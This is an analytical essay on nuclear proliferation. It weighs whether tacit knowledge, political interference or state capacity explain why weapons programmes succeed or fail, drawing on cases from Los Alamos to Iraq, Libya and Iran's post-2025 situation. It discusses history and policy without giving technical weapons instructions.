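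Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain, near the Natanz enrichment site, in the autumn of 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026) attributes this to the Wall Street Journal. Satellite images can't confirm what is inside, but *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building work there in 2026 than in any earlier year. Inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in 2021, so nobody outside Iran knows how many machines it had in storage when the bombing began.

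Israel also attacked Iran's nuclear scientists, reportedly killing at least 14 in June 2025. Israel's ambassador to France said that their deaths would make it much harder for Iran to rebuild its programme, but experts replied that Iran had more scientists who could continue the work. In *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, Agahi (2026) expects such killings to cause only temporary delays, because the victims had already taught others.

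Agahi points out that after the assassination of the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 percent and more use of advanced centrifuges. The assassination was not the only cause, since the law also demanded relief from sanctions. But Iran did enrich more uranium, to higher levels, in the years after he died.

Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites since June 2025. In September 2025 Iran agreed to a procedure for readmitting them, but it cancelled the agreement in November after the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution. In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The strikes destroyed equipment that would take years to replace, but they also ended the inspections that had tracked the uranium almost to the kilogram. Iran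 now has less capacity to build a weapon, but probably a stronger motive. A small enrichment plant could be enough to bring the uranium to weapons grade, because Iran had already done most of the work.

### The treaty conference of 2026

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. Their conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed final document, the third failure in a row, although its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had produced four drafts. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to the Iran conflict. Members could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's breach of its obligations, which also said that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Viet then asked members to agree only on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

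The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". Little has changed legally, because the treaty remains in force for its 191 members with or without a final document. However, Russia would not agree even to a procedural text in 2026, although Soviet and American officials had written much of the treaty together in the 1960s.

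### Which restraints deter, delay or end a programme

The threat of sanctions has probably deterred more countries from starting weapons programmes than controls or attacks have. This is consistent with the decline in new programmes after the late 1970s, but the evidence is indirect because nobody can observe a programme that never began. Inspections contribute because a government fears sanctions only if it expects to be caught. Air strikes seem less useful as a deterrent, since Syria started building its reactor in secret after Israel had destroyed Iraq's.

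Supplier controls, freezes and the destruction of equipment mostly cause delay. Delay can matter a lot if governments change. If a country has a 5 percent chance each year of abandoning its programme for its own reasons, a ten-year delay gives about a 40 percent chance that the programme ends before the country has a bomb. Argentina and Brazil both secretly developed enrichment under military rule, partly because foreign suppliers had refused to sell them what they wanted. Neither had built a weapon when civilian governments took over, and in 1991 the two countries agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

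Few outside measures have ended a programme that was well under way. Taiwan stopped because the United States, its protector, had a well-placed informant and enormous leverage. Iraq stopped only after a lost war and years of inspections. Syria's is the only programme that an air strike seems to have ended by itself. South Africa's leaders chose to give up their weapons as the war in Angola was ending and they were preparing to give up white rule.

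Libya gave up its programme after secret talks with the United States and Britain, which had begun before its centrifuge parts were intercepted. It wanted an end to sanctions and isolation, and an American-led invasion had just overthrown Saddam. The agreement held, and Libya handed over its equipment. But in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a trick to leave the country defenceless.

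## Does building the bomb depend on knowledge that cannot be written down?

Libya bought weapon design documents as well as centrifuge parts, and in 2003 it was still nowhere near having a bomb. Sanctions and inspections explain some failures of this kind, but documents may also leave out much of what a weapons programme has to know. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the best-known case for this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They wanted to know whether people could forget so much about the bomb that they would have to reinvent it, so they first had to show that building it takes tacit knowledge. Their evidence comes from the wartime history of Los Alamos, interviews with weapons designers, and the countries that built the bomb later, and they consider none of these conclusive on its own.

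### A laboratory for 43 people

In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. That autumn the physicist John Manley drew up plans for a new laboratory of 43 people: six theorists, twelve experimentalists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join because the work would be too easy, a story MacKenzie and Spinardi retold in The Independent. Wigner thought the only real difficulty was making the plutonium, and that putting a bomb together afterwards would be "easy and obvious".

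Less than three years later Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, roughly seventy times Manley's figure. It grew partly because managers decided to purify plutonium there instead of at Hanford. But the physicists had also badly underestimated the engineering. For example, they had expected the armed forces to supply a suitable gun for the simpler type of bomb, but ended up designing most of it themselves. Metallurgy, explosives and electronics each needed a long research programme.

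The nuclear physics was much better understood. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures on what was known, which already included the basic idea of the bomb. According to the laboratory's official history, written in 1946, enough was known by the time of the lectures to remove the great uncertainties about the nuclear physics.

Nuclear physics was not enough to build a bomb, but the missing knowledge was not necessarily tacit. The worst shock came in the spring of 1944, when measurements showed that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples physicists had studied before. The laboratory abandoned its planned plutonium weapon in July. The physicists had lacked a measurement, which they could write down once they had it. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this, and admit that the rest of the missing knowledge might also have been explicit,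 but from metallurgy and engineering rather than physics. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but they treat this conclusion as tentative because historians had not studied the record with this question in mind.

Some of what Los Alamos needed looks like tacit skill. Its early theoretical work on implosion was too formal and mathematical, and the team got most of its physical understanding from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British expert on fluids. The laboratory also hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling very small samples. Dennis adds amateur radio, the hobby of almost every technically minded man in America between the wars. Many experimental physicists had taught themselves practical electronics by building and repairing their own sets. Nobody at Los Alamos had built a nuclear weapon before, so any tacit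 knowledge the staff started with came from other work.

### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. During the war, a group of women, mostly scientists' wives, spent weeks doing calculations for the implosion bomb on mechanical calculators. The laboratories later used computer programs, called codes, of 100,000 to a million lines. By the late 1980s, design had become routine enough that some staff found it dull. If explicit knowledge could ever be enough to design a bomb, one would expect it to have been enough by then.

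Weapons designers said they could not work out from basic physics exactly what a particular weapon would do. One thought that the computer codes explained 95 percent of the phenomena at best and sometimes only half. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the measured yield (the energy of the explosion) was within 25 percent of it. The laboratories adjusted their codes to fit test results and did not use a new code until it could reproduce earlier tests. Sometimes nobody knew why a code gave the right answer.

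Where explicit knowledge fell short, designers relied on what they called judgment, a feel for which results to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. They learned it by working beside senior colleagues. A new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another put the number at about seventy.

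Making the weapons also took judgment. Factories sent reports of slightly scratched or nicked parts to the laboratories, where designers decided whether the damage mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. Livermore staff told Congress in 1987 that the documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee that a factory could make the same weapon again.

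The strongest evidence that some of this knowledge *cannot* be written down comes from a designer who tried to put all of it into a classified textbook and failed because it was "too dynamic". This was only one attempt, though, and the laboratories had little need for a textbook while newcomers could learn from the people around them. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) offers a "skeptical economist's guide" to how economists use the idea of tacit knowledge. Similar scepticism is useful here, because some knowledge that has not been written down could be.

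The designers also had an interest in stressing tacit knowledge. Many laboratory staff opposed a comprehensive test ban, and if written knowledge and computers are not enough, the laboratories need to keep testing. The 1987 report to Congress, which supplies several of the most striking statements about judgment, was part of the campaign against a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. The computing specialists did not deny it either, although they might have been expected to argue that the codes were enough.

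That is a fair reply, but people who agree that judgment matters can still disagree about how much. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos say that the reliability of the arsenal ultimately rests on expert judgment. In their view, laboratory experiments and simulations can build and test that judgment as nuclear explosions used to. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who argued for an end to testing, and Richard Garwin, a longtime consultant to the weapons programmes, have disputed this argument. Spinardi (1998), one of the two sociologists, later wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that the content and importance of this knowledge are always open to debate, and that the disagreements follow social interests.

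The sample also has weaknesses. MacKenzie and Spinardi started with well-known members of the laboratories and followed their contacts, so they mostly interviewed senior staff, who have the most reason to value experience. Nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons that left little margin for error. One said that much of the physics of nuclear weapons is "quite forgiving", and the role of judgment in simpler designs is more open to dispute. The interviews are therefore better evidence about maintaining a superpower's arsenal than about building a country's first bomb.

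### Two attempts to copy the same bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi draw two predictions from the view that building a bomb requires tacit knowledge. The first is that later countries would have to create this knowledge again, which in principle need not be easier than it was the first time. If explicit knowledge were enough, any country with fissile material and good instructions could build a bomb without much trouble. The second is that a country that tries to copy a bomb may end up with a different one, because no description is complete. The Soviet Union and Britain are the best tests of both predictions because each decided to copy the American plutonium bomb.

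The Soviet Union had only documents to work from. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb. In the second half of 1945 this description reached Yuli Khariton, who led the weapon project, and a few trusted colleagues. They were already working on their own design but decided that a copy would be safer. Building the copy still took them four years. When Khariton asked for seventy people for the first Soviet weapons laboratory, he was asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The scientists had little experience of production, so in 1948 a senior mechanical engineer joined the laboratory to take charge of production.

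Khariton wrote later that his team "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans. This fits the first prediction, but the repetition could have other explanations. Only a small group saw the documents, so everyone else had to work without them, and a team relying on stolen information would be wise to check it. The documents did save some effort, since they made the Soviets confident enough to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

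Britain also had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, spread across many parts of the laboratory. A 1946 American law ended the collaboration, and under an earlier agreement the British had left their written records behind. When they started their own programme in 1947, they compiled a manual from memory and hoped it would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was the most helpful contributor. He remembered the work exceptionally well because of his spying, and he had taken some papers with him.

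The manual helped the British much less than they had hoped. In 1944 British planners had expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. Los Alamos veterans could list the bomb's parts and explain the principle clearly, but they often did not know how to make the parts. Metallurgy was one of the weak areas, and the team was still solving serious problems in the last months before the October 1952 test.

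Some of this had causes other than missing know-how. Other government organisations were slow to release skilled staff, Britain had less to spend on fissile material, and the team had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were still in America. Those results were explicit knowledge, and the British would have saved time if they had been allowed to keep them.

The evidence supports the second prediction less well. Soviet veterans called their bomb "very close" to the original, with "minor differences" that the historian David Holloway could not get them to specify. The British bomb differed more, but the British had changed it on purpose, so the differences are poor evidence that copying is impossible. They thought it was unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled weapon, and then worried about an accident while the crew assembled it in flight, so the project's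 leader, William Penney, altered the design in 1950. The team changed it again in 1951.

### France, China and Pakistan

France does not seem to have copied anyone. Some French scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but on producing fissile material, not designing the weapon. By 1957 the French project had more than 750 people, not counting those making plutonium, and the number tripled in the next two years. Two of its members later wrote that the atomic bomb is largely "an engineering problem".

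MacKenzie and Spinardi treat China as another country that built the bomb without help from anyone who had designed a successful weapon. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb in 1957 and then broke the promise. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers sent to help them as "mute monks who would read but not speak", though two of them left behind shredded but legible papers when Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960. China's bomb program involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in looking for uranium and refining it.

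Later accounts suggest that the Chinese had more help than this. The Nuclear Museum describes a Soviet delegation, led by E. A. Negin, that came to Beijing in June 1958 to explain "how a nuclear weapon is made". The Wilson Center lists warhead design and production as part of Soviet assistance, although it confirms that the promised teaching model never arrived. A briefing offers much less than years of working side by side, and the Chinese still had to do the practical work themselves. But China is not a clear example of a country that learned without personal contact.

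MacKenzie and Spinardi's test is also too narrow, because it covers only contact with people from a successful *weapons* team, and scientists can pick up much of the relevant skill elsewhere. Carrigan found that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work and relied almost entirely on their own citizens, many of whom had trained in foreign laboratories, often on civilian projects. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and at least one of them later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. France and China also sent scientists abroad in the 1950s.

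Pakistan may be the most direct test of how much a bomb design helps. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan detailed plans for a successfully tested bomb, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master it. One official compared the plans to a recipe, which doesn't guarantee a good cake on the first attempt. According to press reports cited by Dennis, China also supplied enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but Dennis thinks the gift hardly sped Pakistan up.

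If all this is true, Pakistan had the material and the instructions, but a lack of skill still delayed it. The evidence is thin, though, and comes mostly from officials and newspapers. Someone familiar with the programme told MacKenzie and Spinardi privately that the story of the copied design might be wrong. Nobody outside Pakistan knows exactly when it could first have assembled a working bomb. Pakistan may also have had political reasons not to finish one, since it was receiving large amounts of American aid. The other recent case MacKenzie and Spinardi examine is Iraq, which bought much of its equipment abroad and left inspectors a far better record.

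### The second American laboratory

Livermore opened in California in September 1952. Its staff were cleared to read whatever Los Alamos had written down and could use the American stock of fissile material, but few of them had designed a weapon before. The core was about forty people from Berkeley, roughly half of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. They could have asked Los Alamos for advice, but the two laboratories were on bad terms, partly because Livermore's founder, Edward Teller, had criticised Los Alamos.

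Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, were fizzles, meaning they produced far less energy than intended. The first was so weak that it left the test tower standing. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb, tested in April 1954, gave less than a tenth of the expected yield. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

Livermore looks like an unusually good test because neither a lack of fissile material nor a lack of documents can explain its early failures. Its capable, well-funded physicists took about two and a half years to produce a weapon that worked. However, they wanted to do something different from Los Alamos rather than build the weapons described in the documents, and they chose an unfamiliar material for their first two tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this was part of the reason for the failures. Livermore's record shows that reading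 about existing bombs did not enable newcomers to design a new kind, but it does not show how well they would have copied an existing one.

### How long each programme took

MacKenzie and Spinardi give a start date for each successful programme and the date of its first test, or of its first weapon where there was no confirmed test. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those dates.

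| Country | Start | First test or weapon | Years | Multiple of the American time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1.7 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1.7 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | 2.7 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 3.0 |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Israel | About 1957 | About 1968 | 11 | 3.7 |
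| Pakistan | About 1974 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Among the countries whose programmes can be dated, the United States built the bomb fastest, even though later programmes knew that it would work and could concentrate on one fissile material and one design. But those programmes did not have the American economy behind them.

The figures depend partly on the dates used. Dennis notes that President Roosevelt first approved the American effort in October 1941. Counting from then, the Americans took three years and nine months, and the Soviets took only slightly longer. Both Israeli dates are approximate, and if the first weapon dates from 1967, Israel took ten years instead of eleven. The Chinese start date is firmer, since Zhang's account in *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* also begins in 1955.

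A bigger difficulty is that every country in the table had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon. If the material takes five years and the design takes two, and separate teams work on them at the same time, the first bomb will be ready after five years, even if a shortage of know-how doubles the design time to four. A programme's total length may therefore be no indication of how hard the design was.

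MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that there is no way of knowing how long the design work would have taken if fissile material had been available from the start, and that urgency, money and equipment also made a difference. They therefore decline to estimate how long it takes to design a nuclear weapon. Their argument rests more on the histories, which describe long struggles with practical problems in every well-documented programme.

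Producing uranium or plutonium also takes know-how, so a lack of know-how may partly explain a long wait for either material. According to Carrigan, Iranian engineers had everything they needed to make centrifuges, but a small assembly mistake destroyed many of the machines. The engineers found the cause by trial and error, after losing a number of centrifuges and probably several weeks.

Comparing Britain and France casts some doubt on the view that know-how was the main obstacle. By these dates both took five years, although Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and a manual they had written together, while France apparently had neither. The comparison is rough because France started eight years later and could benefit from what had been published in the meantime. Even so, if experience of the American programme had saved several years, one would expect Britain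 to have taken at least somewhat less time than France.

Dennis calls tacit knowledge a "show slower" instead of a show stopper, which seems about right. He concludes that a programme without it will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it altogether.

### First tests that worked

If foreign programmes lacked essential skills, some of their first tests should have failed. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell, none did. An informed source told them that rumours of a failed Indian test before the successful one in 1974 were false, although the Indians had run into a serious problem. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the successes count against a strong version of their argument.

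They reply that the successes followed years of experiments, and that several of these countries later had fizzles. Fissile material was also so expensive and took so long to make that nobody wanted to waste the first batch, so programmes put enormous effort into testing everything else beforehand. Livermore could take more risks because it could draw on the national stock. A successful first test may therefore mean that a team had already learned what it needed to know from experiments that used up no fissile material.

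This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a failed test would count as evidence that the team lacked tacit knowledge and a successful one as evidence that the team had acquired it. Looking at how much work a country had to do before its test avoids this problem, but most records other than the Soviet and British ones don't allow it. North Korea has since had a less successful first test. It produced less than a kiloton in 2006, and many analysts regarded it as a partial failure.

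### The hydrogen bomb came faster

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and can be far more powerful. Most countries that built one developed it faster than the Americans had, although it might be expected to need even more unwritten skill than an atomic bomb. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, the United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) counts an earlier Chinese test, on 28 December 1966, which would shorten China's interval to two years and two months. The Soviet and British figures may be too low, because historians disagree about whether the first tests those countries claimed as thermonuclear should count as such.

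MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step. Their interviewees were more confident that written theory covered the thermonuclear part of the weapon than that it covered the atomic bomb inside it. The seven years the Americans took are also a poor standard, because some of that time went on political opposition and serious doubts about whether the early designs could work, whereas everyone who came later knew that it could be done.

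The fast progress also fits the view that experience matters a great deal. By the time these countries started on the hydrogen bomb, they had laboratories, factories, test sites and hundreds of people who had just built a nuclear weapon. China's scientists had needed about nine years to reach their first atomic test, but they did not have to learn everything again for the hydrogen bomb.

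## Can a programme fail for want of know-how when the design is no secret?

In the mid-1960s three young physicists who had never worked on weapons used public information to design an atomic bomb that experts thought would work. In the 1980s Iraq had trained physicists, documents, imported equipment and about a billion dollars, but after nearly a decade of serious effort it had no bomb.

### The Nth Country Experiment

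Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the Nth Country Experiment, a secret project that began at the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1964, when Pentagon officials were worried about which country would next acquire nuclear weapons. Livermore chose three postdoctoral physicists because they knew nothing about how such weapons work. The aim was to find out whether "a few capable physicists" with only unclassified information could produce a credible design, one that would give a small country real influence abroad.

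They started in a university library, where they found much useful material that the American "Atoms for Peace" programme had released for civilian purposes. They worked part-time for three years and had access to a computer. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and an intermediary took the description to weapons designers whose names they never learned. The designers calculated what would have happened and sent back the result.

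The three submitted their design in 1967 and got no verdict on it until the Pentagon had sent them on a lecture tour of government agencies and laboratories. After the last briefing, a Livermore designer told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. One of them, Dave Dobson, later said their big advantage over the wartime physicists was knowing that a bomb could work.

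Nautilus concludes that a new country would lack fissile material, not scientific know-how. That is reasonable for design on paper. The whole effort took less than nine person-years, a tiny fraction of what the British weapon had required. A small design team also seems to have been enough in practice, since a review in The New York Review of Books credits Pakistan's design to about half a dozen physicists with rather primitive computers.

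But nobody built or tested the three physicists' bomb. The anonymous designers' answers replaced the experiments on which the Soviet and British teams had spent much of their time. The three never had to work out whether a strange result came from a bad idea or a faulty instrument, or ask a workshop for a part it didn't know how to make. The people who judged their design had years of experience with weapons, and a country starting from published sources would have nobody like that to tell it whether its design was good.

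### Iraq and the limits of bought machines

A country might get around a shortage of skill by buying black boxes, devices it can use without knowing how to build them. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator invented by Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about it, but in the 1930s other laboratories often couldn't build one without help from one of his students. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists in the United States, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his worked. Today companies sell particle accelerators to industry.

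Hymans writes in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that Iraq spent a billion dollars on its nuclear programme and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, called the programme "a spectacular failure" and thought it was probably one of the most expensive industrial projects in history for the amount of material it produced.

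The Iraqis had chosen a difficult method to enrich uranium, relying on the calutrons Lawrence had developed for Oak Ridge during the war. Dennis points out that after a year of operation even the Americans had only enough enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Foreign intelligence agencies seem to have misjudged Iraq because they expected it to begin where other countries had left off. The Iraqis also worked on centrifuges, and according to Carrigan they had the specifications from a 1960 report.

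Iraq's purchases helped less than one might expect because nobody was openly selling a working enrichment plant. Iraq could buy machine tools, components and materials, but still needed people who knew how to turn them into a plant. By contrast, a laboratory that buys a DNA-copying machine gets something the manufacturer has tested and will repair. Iraq's suppliers offered nothing like that, and Hymans describes them as unreliable and exploitative.

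After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq started a "crash programme" to make a single bomb within months, using the small amount of highly enriched uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its research reactors. Hymans says the effort ran into technical problems and made almost no progress. This is the best evidence from Iraq that it lacked more than fissile material. However, the programme had only a few months before war began, which is too short to show how long the remaining work would have taken.

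Scholars disagree about how close Iraq came. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who wrote *Unclear Physics: Why Iraq and Libya Failed to Build Nuclear Weapons*, said at a seminar at the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, that Iraq could have succeeded during the 1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait (VCDNP 2017). Hymans thinks that even the IAEA, which Washington considered too complacent, overestimated Iraq's progress. He also objects to imagining the invasion away, since it followed from Saddam's political needs and personality. In his view, Saddam had basically given up on the scientists by then, and later made the leading ones stay in their facilities as human shields against American bombs. But the crash programme came after the invasion, which suggests that Saddam still hoped to get a bomb from them.

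### Libya's crates

In the late 1990s the Khan network sold Libya a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant, supposedly a "turnkey" system that would need less expertise to run. When inspectors came to remove the equipment after Libya gave up its programme, they found much of it still in its original packing crates.

Libya had very few people who could have used the design. The IAEA sent instructors to teach nuclear physics and engineering, but according to The New York Review of Books, no one came to the lectures and the instructors gave up. Braut-Hegghammer found that almost every Libyan initiative stalled, mainly because officials couldn't find the staff. The same officials believed they were only five years from a bomb.

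Dennis adds that Libya had bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in its armed forces could operate. Even if the Khan network had delivered everything it promised, Libya would have depended on it for every skill and been unable to tell whether the goods were defective.

Libya is a poor test of whether tacit knowledge matters, though people often cite it as proof. The country was short of people who knew university physics and engineering, which textbooks cover. Its failure shows at most that a kit and a set of drawings are useless to a country without a technical workforce. Iraq had such a workforce, so its failure is more puzzling.

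### Rulers who interfered

Hymans's explanation, which he set out at length in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), starts from the declining success rate of nuclear weapons projects. He counts seventeen "dedicated" projects, meaning those that followed a clear decision at the highest political level. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, after about seventeen years on average. If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, later projects should have done better, because much more information was public and much more equipment was for sale.

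He doesn't think money explains this, because the countries that failed were on average richer per person at the start than those that succeeded. He also doubts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the main cause of the slowdown, since inspections were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown had begun long before then.

Hymans blames the failures on management. In the early successful projects, scientists and engineers controlled their own work, even under Stalin. The New York Review of Books repeated a story that Stalin told his secret police chief to leave the physicists alone because "we can shoot them later". Most later projects took place in what political scientists call neopatrimonial states, where officials answer to a "big man" more than to rules. Such a ruler can easily override experts and promote flatterers, and Hymans expects more interference from rulers who want the bomb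 more.

Iraq's regime arrested and tortured Hussein Shahristani, one of the nuclear programme's leaders, and put Jafar Dhia Jafar under house arrest after he tried to defend him. Saddam later gave control of the programme to his son-in-law, who had no technical competence and kept announcing absurd deadlines. The scientists placated him with reports he couldn't understand. Hymans says the Osirak raid had made the scientists enthusiastic about building a bomb, but that years of distrust and bullying wore down their enthusiasm.

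China's bomb project succeeded under Mao Zedong, who was as domineering as any ruler, but General Nie Rongzhen, who ran it, protected the experts from politics. He liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." China tested its bomb three years ahead of its original target and two years before Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent many leading scientists to work on farms. The nuclear submarine project was still unfinished when the Cultural Revolution began, and it suffered badly. Both projects had the same ruler and drew on Chinese scientists, so the comparison is good evidence that management matters, although a submarine is a different engineering problem.

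Poor managers also find it hard to judge the experts they hire. In Argentina, President Juan Perón gave an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, a large laboratory on an island in the Andes. Perón then announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, but Richter had misread the results of his own experiment. The head of the Argentine physics association said that he was now unwilling to serve Perón.

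Cases like this help to explain Carrigan's finding that successful programmes rarely recruit foreigners for important work. They also help to explain why a major fear of the 1990s, that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to would-be nuclear states, mostly did not come true. Those who emigrated went overwhelmingly to the West. Iran may be an exception, since Dennis cites a 2011 IAEA report suggesting that a former Soviet weapons scientist had instructed its engineers.

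McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, praise Hymans's book, but Gaurav Kampani is not convinced that meddling leaders caused the failures, and Matthew Fuhrmann wants more attention to other explanations.

Michael Chase lists Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria as failures, and Iran as undecided. Foreign pressure or force ended the South Korean, Syrian and Iraqi projects, so these three cases don't show that the scientists would have failed if left alone. The average of seventeen years is also fragile because it rests on only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa took about eight years by MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, so the other two must have averaged more than twenty, and both had to work around export controls or sanctions. The slowdown is real, but bad management probably caused only part of it.

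### States that couldn't organise the work

Braut-Hegghammer puts less weight on the ruler's meddling and more on the state's capacity. She argues that neither Saddam nor Muammar Gaddafi made the bomb his top priority, and that both had weakened the institutions a weapons programme needs. In her view, a ruler with enormous personal power can still succeed, but only with a capable state behind him. This explains more easily than Hymans's theory why Iraq got much further than Libya although both rulers governed similarly. Iraq had universities, engineers and ministries that could run large projects.

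Organisation can matter more than any single skill because it affects every task in a programme. Suppose a programme has to complete six difficult tasks, such as recruiting specialists, building a plant and keeping it running. A well-organised state with a 95 percent chance of completing each task has about a 74 percent chance of completing all six. A badly organised state with a 70 percent chance at each has only about a 12 percent chance. An intelligence agency that examined the tasks separately could easily overrate the badly organised state, which is likely to complete any one of them.

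Each of the three explanations implies a different pattern of failure. If the problem is a lack of tacit knowledge, even a competent, well-run team with good documents should struggle, then improve quickly once someone with experience joins. Livermore's early fizzles fit this pattern, at least partly. If rulers are the problem, the same scientists should do better when left alone, as in China under Nie. If the state is weak, the trouble should also appear in ordinary matters like hiring and construction, and in projects unrelated to nuclear weapons. Libya fits this last pattern very well.

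Iraq fits all three to some extent, and they are hard to separate there because bad management can prevent people from acquiring tacit knowledge. Engineers learn by trying things, admitting what didn't work and trying again, and they need to stay together for years to do it. A team that has to hide its problems from Saddam Hussein's son-in-law will learn slowly even if it has excellent documents and equipment.

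### Kemp's small teams

The physicist R. Scott Kemp disputes much of this. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states can now build the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s technology, without foreign help or controlled imports. If he is right, neither a shortage of skill nor export controls can do much to stop a determined country from producing highly enriched uranium.

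The gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its wartime peak. By the 1960s, Kemp writes in a passage reproduced in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year. The comparison is a little unfair because, by Kemp's account, the Oak Ridge plant could supply about twenty bombs a year. That is still 600 people per bomb, more than ten times the few dozen needed for the centrifuge plant.

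Much of Kemp's evidence comes from the history of centrifuge programmes. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that his study covered 21 of them and included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources." Citing the same article, Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities had no outside help.

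In a lecture at MIT in autumn 2025, Kemp put the average development time, starting from nothing, at about 24 months. Australia's programme was the slowest on record, taking about six years to produce a working machine. It never employed more than six people, and none of them had worked on enrichment or in a closely related field. Kemp compares the effort to three or four doctoral dissertations.

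Governments had long worried about this. When the centrifuge was new, an official American report judged that it could enable 20 to 30 more countries to produce uranium-235, according to a Wilson Center summary. As with the forecasts of the early 1960s, the estimate of who would be *able* to do it may have been roughly right.

Kemp's average of 24 months covers only research and development, up to the point where a country is ready to build a plant good enough for a bomb. It does not include building the plant, running it for long enough, or making a weapon. Hymans's seventeen-year average covers all of these stages, often carried out in secret and against foreign opposition, so the two averages can both be correct.

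The countries in Kemp's sample also differ from those that most worried other governments. Australia, Italy and Sweden had good engineers and functioning institutions, and nobody was trying to sabotage their work. By contrast, the presentation *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* says that the countries of most concern, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea, could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit procurement. Buying parts doesn't prove that they couldn't have made them, since buying may have looked quicker. But if centrifuges were easy for everyone to make, Iran would probably have progressed faster, especially with the Khan network's designs.

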